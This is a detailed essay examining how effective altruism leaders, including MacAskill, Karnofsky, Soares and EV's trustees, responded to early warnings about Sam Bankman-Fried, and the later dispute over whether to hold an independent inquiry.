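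Some people in the movement had newer doubts. Jonas V checked his prediction records and found that in November 2021 he had put the risk of FTX losing customers' funds at 10% a year. He had also worried that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly, partly to prop up the price of its own tokens, and he had argued against putting FTX's name on the foundation. He told one person all of this, but when he checked later, that person had forgotten most of it. He thought much of it might never have reached MacAskill, partly because people saw MacAskill as a supporter of Bankman-Fried.

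These doubts were real but limited. Jonas V was worried about hacks and bad investments, not fraud. He had lowered his estimate to 5% by March 2022, when users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 1.3% chance that FTX would default on any customer funds within the year. He lost some of his own savings when FTX went bankrupt. The records support MacAskill's claim that hardly anyone foresaw the fraud. They also show that he was wrong to assume people had no complaints because he heard none, since his closeness to Bankman-Fried was one reason they didn't tell him. A July 2022 message on a leaders' Slack channel shows that the warnings had not stopped altogether.

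### Elon Musk and the public praise

When Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, whom he called "my collaborator". According to messages TIME quoted, Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

MacAskill explained in his post that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment that would give him more money to donate later. Bankman-Fried also thought that a blockchain, the shared digital ledger on which cryptocurrencies run, could help with moderating content. MacAskill had no strong view on either idea and just wanted Bankman-Fried and Musk to talk. He was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half of his fortune, a gift that would have been worth over $100 billion.

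Forum users mostly argued about whether the blockchain idea made sense. Elizabeth suggested that MacAskill could have better defended himself by saying that the introduction had taken little effort and he hadn't thought hard about it. But MacAskill was answering a question about why Bankman-Fried should spend billions on Twitter, and his reply explains why he made the introduction, not why he endorsed Bankman-Fried. When Musk asked him about Bankman-Fried's character, MacAskill expressed no reservation, although people had complained to him about it four years earlier.

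MacAskill listed every occasion he could find on which he had spoken publicly about Bankman-Fried. He wrote that he'd had "issues with him, especially his overconfidence", but had been excited by how much good Bankman-Fried seemed likely to do. He now hated that his praise had helped Bankman-Fried's reputation. He denied deliberately misrepresenting how Bankman-Fried lived. He had once called it "awesome" that a billionaire drove a Corolla, and he still thought that what he saw, such as the shabby clothes and the lack of holidays, had been consistent with Bankman-Fried planning to give away 99% of his wealth. When he asked about the $30 million Bahamas penthouse that Bankman-Fried shared with nine others, Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, told him that little else was available. After FTX collapsed, MacAskill listened again to an old interview in which Bankman-Fried said that he liked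 nice apartments.

Accounts also differ on how close the two men were. TIME called them old friends. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that they had met one to one perhaps half a dozen times and had never "hung out as friends". Yet TIME reported that in August 2022 he had invited guests to a dinner for his new book hosted by "my friend, Sam Bankman-Fried". People use "friend" loosely in invitations, and the interview may well be more exact. But MacAskill had made the friendship look closer than he later described it, and one early Alameda employee thought this appearance had helped to keep people quiet.

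### The lessons he drew

MacAskill thought he had been too trusting, especially of people who seemed to be on the same side. In September 2022 he learned from Michael Lewis that FTX was trying to raise money in Saudi Arabia. He found this odd and asked Singh whether the company was in trouble, and Singh said no. MacAskill said on Making Sense that Singh had also repeatedly assured him that FTX held itself to higher standards than its rivals, because it wanted regulators' approval and because people who promise to give their money away invite closer scrutiny. Singh later pleaded guilty to fraud. MacAskill now assumes that effective altruists have about average integrity, however generous they are.

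His other main lesson was that oversight predicts people's behavior better than character does. He drew on *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar criminals by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who found that many had excellent reputations and committed their crimes almost without thinking. FTX had no working board, risk department or chief financial officer, and facts like these are easier to check than a person's honesty. He told Clearer Thinking that the same reasoning applies to AI companies, where having "the good guys" in charge matters less than whether they face proper oversight and incentives.

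Greenberg doubted that character matters so little. He suggested that people with certain traits might be five or ten times more likely to commit a serious fraud. MacAskill thought that was probably right, but doubted that anyone could measure such traits well enough to rely on them. In the comments on spencerg's *What should the EA community learn from the FTX / SBF disaster?* (2024), the Forum post announcing the interview, Ryan Carey noted that the other FTX defendants had admitted knowing that what they did was wrong, which seems inconsistent with thoughtlessness. Another user quoted Soltes himself as saying that Bernie Madoff, one of MacAskill's examples of a respected man who went wrong, showed many symptoms of psychopathy. David Althaus saw no need to choose between character and governance, since an organisation needs both good structures and people who can judge character.

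A reader who agreed with MacAskill about governance asked why nobody at the foundation had asked about the lack of a board in late 2021, if it was such a clear warning sign. MacAskill had spoken as though he learned of it only after the collapse, and he did not say what checks he or Beckstead had made before he began advising the fund. The complaints of 2018 were also partly about governance. Even if people told MacAskill only that Bankman-Fried was reckless and uninterested in management, he had good reason three years later to find out who was supervising Bankman-Fried.

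## Other leaders' accounts and the demand for a public inquiry

MacAskill did not describe what he had heard about Bankman-Fried until more than a year after Holden Karnofsky and Nate Soares had each acknowledged hearing complaints.

### Karnofsky and Soares

Karnofsky said in an interview that people had left Alameda "very upset with how things had gone down", and that some had told him what went wrong. He could see reasons to imagine "low-integrity behavior", but he did not think he had known anything that should have led him to expect what happened, or that put him in a position to denounce Bankman-Fried.

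These remarks appear in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, an anonymous Forum post of July 2024. They probably come from Sigal Samuel's *How to reform effective altruism after Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), a Vox interview whose podcast version, *Can effective altruism be redeemed?*, was released on 23 January 2023. If so, Karnofsky had acknowledged the complaints seven weeks before TIME published its article, and his failure to answer Alter's questions looks less like an attempt to hide the complaints. It also matters less whether Mac Aulay contacted him, since other people from Alameda had.

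Karnofsky wrote on the Forum that FTX and effective altruism became linked mainly because Bankman-Fried was famous and often talked about the movement, which nobody else could control. Some people had asked Bankman-Fried to talk about it less, but Karnofsky did not say who they were or whether the events of 2018 had worried them. He also admitted, in *Holden Karnofsky's recent comments on FTX*, that before the collapse he had been coming to favour less caution at Open Philanthropy, partly because people around FTX seemed to be succeeding without much caution. MacAskill had drawn a similar lesson from FTX's growth.

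Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote most of *A personal reflection on SBF* (Soares, 2023) in November 2022 and posted it the following February, after his colleague Rob Bensinger argued that people should say plainly what they had known and when.

Several of Soares's friends had worked at Alameda, and in early 2018 he heard that they had been hurt in the split. He offered sympathy but didn't ask for details, because he made a habit of ignoring community quarrels and thought the firm was defunct. In late 2020 one friend told him more, and he came away with the impression that Bankman-Fried was "unfair, socially ruthless, and willing to betray handshake agreements". Soares urged the friend to speak publicly and offered his support. The friend declined, having already told others in the movement to no effect.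 The friend later said some of them had answered roughly that if sociopaths were going to be in power, "they might as well be EA sociopaths".

A few months later, Soares told someone else, in a chat message he still has, that he thought Bankman-Fried had "fewer principles than most community members". At about the same time, MIRI sold some donated cryptocurrency to Alameda. Days before FTX failed, a trader asked Soares whether Bankman-Fried had stolen customers' money, and Soares said he would be pretty surprised.

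Soares blamed himself for a mistake in reasoning. When his friend asked whether it would be good for Bankman-Fried to succeed, Soares took this as a question about motives. He believed Bankman-Fried meant well, so he weighed the good intentions against the bad stories and ended up unsure. In his view, he should have seen that the stories could be true even if Bankman-Fried meant well, and that a well-meaning man could do a lot of harm in pursuing his goals.

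This is the best first-hand account of a warning that anyone in the movement has published, and part of it is based on a message written at the time. It shows that someone was telling people about broken promises by 2020, and that at least one senior figure heard this without suspecting theft. But Soares did not name the friend or the people who had dismissed the friend, and he did not witness those conversations. The friend may also have talked to Alter, in which case Soares's account and hers partly depend on the same witness.

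### The people who left Alameda

Mac Aulay wrote her thread about leaving Alameda on 16 November 2022, five days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. According to Fortune (2022), she said that she had not spoken to Bankman-Fried since 2018, and that her new firm's only connection with him was that it had recently begun trading small amounts on FTX. She declined to comment further to Semafor. On the Forum, a user who knew about early Alameda asked others to respect the silence of people who would not say whom they had told. The user wrote that the leaders who had heard the details "know exactly who they are" and could come forward at any time.

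Ben West, who left Alameda in the split after about three months there, thought TIME had made Bankman-Fried look worse than he was. In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, West (2023) agreed that the firm's accounts were bad, and said he might have predicted trouble from this. But Bankman-Fried had not minded when West advised job candidates to stay away, and West's severance agreement did not forbid him to criticise the firm. Soares had avoided asking his friend for details partly because he believed the friend had signed an agreement not to criticise it.

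West had also left before signing any paperwork for his shares. Alameda could have given him nothing, but it paid him in cash for the amount he and Bankman-Fried had informally agreed on. He was at least 80% confident that the dispute over Bankman-Fried's 40% stake was more complicated than TIME implied, though he did not know what had happened. His experience is good evidence that Bankman-Fried did not mistreat everyone who left. It does not contradict the source who remembered Bankman-Fried boasting that MacAskill and Karnofsky would take his side, because Bankman-Fried had more reason to threaten a rival for control of the firm than to threaten a recent recruit.

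### Beckstead, Todd and the CEA trustees

Of the three leaders TIME named, Beckstead has said the least. His August 2023 statement in *Nick Beckstead is leaving the Effective Ventures boards* covers his recusals and his pride in the charities' work but does not mention the complaints.

A commenter there used archived web pages to work out who was on CEA's board in 2018, when, according to Semafor, the trustees considered the allegations. The commenter named MacAskill, the philosopher Toby Ord and probably Beckstead, but could not rule out that Hilary Greaves had already replaced Beckstead. These were the trustees of the UK charity, whereas Bankman-Fried sat on the US board, so the list shows only who might have taken part in the discussion. Semafor's *Charity money launched Sam Bankman-Fried's empire* adds that Alameda employees had approached the board themselves, which, if right, means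 the trustees did not have to rely on gossip.

In March 2023, Ben Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and led it for years, called the collapse the worst setback the movement had ever faced. He also wrote about 6,000 words on how it had changed his mind, without mentioning the 2018 warnings. One of his lessons was that trustworthy people around a worrying person may not prevent dangerous behaviour, especially if that person is strong-willed. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* suggests that Todd probably had Alameda in mind. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that some of 80,000 Hours' staff had been among those who left Alameda and thought Bankman-Fried was a bad actor. If so, the organisation could have learned about the split from its own employees while it was promoting him.

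### The Slack warning of July 2022

In July 2022, four months before FTX collapsed, someone warned a private Slack group of EA leaders that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* quotes Gideon Lewis-Kraus's account of the warning in the New Yorker. The sender wrote that Bankman-Fried's reputation was very bad in some circles and closely tied to effective altruism in others, and that there was "some chance" of it getting "much, much worse". The sender called this a major public relations vulnerability.

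A member of the group told Lewis-Kraus that the message had received "surprisingly little engagement", mostly people saying thanks for the flag. The member could not imagine that it had gone unnoticed. MacAskill told Lewis-Kraus that he did not recall seeing it.

MacAskill may well have missed the Slack message, since such messages are easy to overlook. But if members thanked the writer, some of them must have read it, and by July 2024 none had said so publicly or explained what they did next. Nobody had publicly denied that the message existed either. Unlike the 2018 warnings, it concerned a possible crime and came when the Future Fund was already giving money away. It did not say what the crime was, though, and the writer seems to have worried mainly about the movement's image. Leaders who took it seriously could at least have told CEA's communications staff, but nobody has said whether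 they did.

### Why Rebecca Kagan resigned

Rebecca Kagan left the board of EV's US charity in April 2023. Robinson, Ross and Beckstead (2023) said in *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* that she disagreed with the boards' strategy and approach over the previous few months, and that she planned to say more. In January the US board had only three members, and because Beckstead was recused, Kagan was one of two trustees who could deal with FTX.

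She did not explain herself until 2024, because writing about it was very hard on her and she had not expected it to make a difference. She then wrote that she disagreed with both the board and the movement's leaders over their actions before and after the collapse. She said some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, tied the community to FTX, and then shown no interest in reforms or investigations.

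Kagan asked for an inquiry, "done externally and shared publicly", into the mistakes made in the movement's relationship with FTX. She described the Mintz investigation as narrow and concerned mainly with EV's legal exposure. Robinson later described broader aims for it. Both accounts may be right, since an organisation can hope to learn from an investigation that its lawyers then design for another purpose.

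Her criticism carries more weight than most because she was in the boardroom during the crisis. But she did not name the leaders or describe the signs they had ignored, so readers cannot tell whether she meant anything beyond what journalists had already reported.

### The public record in July 2024

*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, published anonymously three months after MacAskill's account, collected what was publicly known and compared it with the leaders' statements. Its author thought it "incredibly unlikely" that any of them knew of the fraud or should have foreseen it, but complained that they had not been open about their dealings with Bankman-Fried and that the community therefore could not learn from its mistakes.

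By May 2017, before Alameda existed, Bankman-Fried was one of four people who had given 80,000 Hours more than £100,000. The organisation had raised about £1 million in its first six years, so he gave at least a tenth of that. Bankman-Fried was also one of CEA's largest donors while MacAskill was its chief executive, and worked there as director of development for about two months just before founding Alameda. MacAskill mentioned the donations only briefly on Clearer Thinking, and the author found no mention of the job in any leader's reflections on the collapse.

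Unlike the Future Fund's grants, these gifts came early enough to have affected how leaders treated the 2018 complaints. When the managers left Alameda, they complained to leaders who knew Bankman-Fried as an important donor and former colleague. That may have made the complaints harder to believe, although nobody has shown that it did.

The author also made the strong point that records might settle some of the disagreements. The CEA review that TIME reported and the trustees' discussion that Semafor reported could be the same event with a mistaken date, but either way, minutes or notes may survive.

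Many of the post's open questions are similarly specific:

- Who saw the Slack warning, and what did they do?
- Did any EA leader vouch for Bankman-Fried to Jaan Tallinn or Luke Ding, who financed Alameda?
- What checks did Beckstead make when he set up the Future Fund?
- Does Mac Aulay agree with MacAskill's description of their angry phone call?

The post was sometimes too hard on the leaders. It says the Charity Commission finished its inquiry in December 2023, but the Commission did not publish its report until May 2024, so leaders had only two months in which neither investigation gave them a reason to keep quiet. The post also overstates how definite TIME was about when MacAskill himself was warned.

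In the comments, someone who had worked on reforming the movement after FTX offered a less sinister explanation for the lack of an inquiry. The commenter said that no organisation had thought it was its job to investigate a donor as powerful as Bankman-Fried, and that leaders now saw no great mystery in what had happened. There was also little money available for an inquiry except from Open Philanthropy, which provided most of CEA's funding. The author agreed that there had been no malicious conspiracy, but thought nobody had properly diagnosed these weaknesses, let alone fixed them.

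### Whether the new boards were a reform

Robinson, who by 2024 was running CEA as well as EV's US charity, told the Washington Post that they had "reformed the governance of our organization" by replacing leaders on the board and the staff. The July 2024 post called this potentially misleading, since Kagan had left because she thought there was too little reform. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thought the claim about staff was "straightforwardly false". He had repeatedly asked whether any staff had lost their jobs over FTX and had not heard of one. MacAskill had told Clearer Thinking that the collapse did not directly cause the turnover, though burnout from dealing with it had driven some people out.

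Robinson gave more detail in October 2024, saying that EV now looked for trustees with experience running organisations, whereas it had once favoured philosophers and people who knew the movement well. It explicitly considered candidates' integrity, asked about their conflicts of interest, and spoke to former colleagues the candidates had not chosen. It had also hired chief executives and lawyers and told them to make the charities more professional.

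These reforms make it less likely that a future board would dismiss complaints about a donor. But EV's trustees left for many reasons, and it replaced them as they went. It has not said that it removed anyone for how they handled the warnings. Robinson's remark to the Washington Post made the turnover sound more deliberate than it was.

### Robinson's case against an inquiry

In the same October 2024 post, Robinson explained why he was not convinced that EV or CEA should pay for a public investigation. He thought some people wanted one to restore trust, by identifying anyone who was untrustworthy or to blame and reassuring the public that nothing important remained hidden. That would mean finding out who knew what and when. Others, he thought, wanted to improve the movement's culture and practices, which called for a study of its systems, perhaps like the "blameless postmortems" the aviation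 industry uses to learn from accidents.

He expected either kind of inquiry to fail. Courts and journalists had already examined FTX at length, and some of the people who asked him for an inquiry did not know how much was public. Anything new would have to come from people with private information, who risked lawsuits and public criticism if they cooperated. An investigator would probably have to promise them anonymity and leave out the details. Without those details, readers could not judge whether the inquiry had been thorough or impartial, so it would do little to restore their trust.

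Robinson also doubted that anyone suitable could carry out an inquiry. He thought sceptics would not believe an investigator from EV, CEA or another established EA organisation. An outsider would struggle to understand the community, and he doubted that its members, with their unusually high standards of evidence, would find an outsider's conclusions convincing. Given the Mintz legal fees, he also thought the money an inquiry would cost could be better spent. He accepted that the chance of success might be higher than he believed. He added that anyone with information was free to publish it, since EV's communications policy no longer prevented them.

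Bensinger had answered the point about confidentiality earlier that year. He argued that an investigator could share some facts privately and still publish the broad outline and many of the details, while taking basic steps to protect the innocent. Another Forum user had suggested that EV could announce a list of questions in advance, including whether anyone had tried to silence people with concerns about Bankman-Fried. EV would also commit the investigator to say how strongly the evidence supported each answer, so readers would know if EV withheld one.

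That proposal answers much of Robinson's objection. He is probably right that a full account of private conversations would be hard to get, and that an anonymised one would leave some people unconvinced. But his argument about what courts and journalists had already uncovered applies mainly to FTX, while Kagan and the July post were asking about EA organisations. An investigator could establish some of the facts from those organisations' Slack messages and any board minutes from 2018, without relying on a frightened witness's memory. Robinson also led two of the organisations that an inquiry would examine, which is a reason for someone else to make the decision.

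Other effective altruists opposed an inquiry for a different reason. One argued on the Forum that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, so there was little point in finding out whether leaders should have responded to them better. No bank would be satisfied with a system that relied on its executives hearing gossip. In 2023, West had similarly called for routine checks on donors that did not depend on anyone noticing a warning sign. Another user objected to the word "rumour", because people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had reported serious dishonesty that they had seen firsthand. This user also wanted to know whether any leader had accepted that Bankman-Fried might be dodgy and backed him anyway for the money, a question that better checks on donors would not answer.

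EV was already shutting down when Robinson wrote that it had no plans for any further investigation. Months earlier, one Forum user had predicted that if EV waited long enough, its reason for not holding an inquiry would be that it was disbanding anyway.
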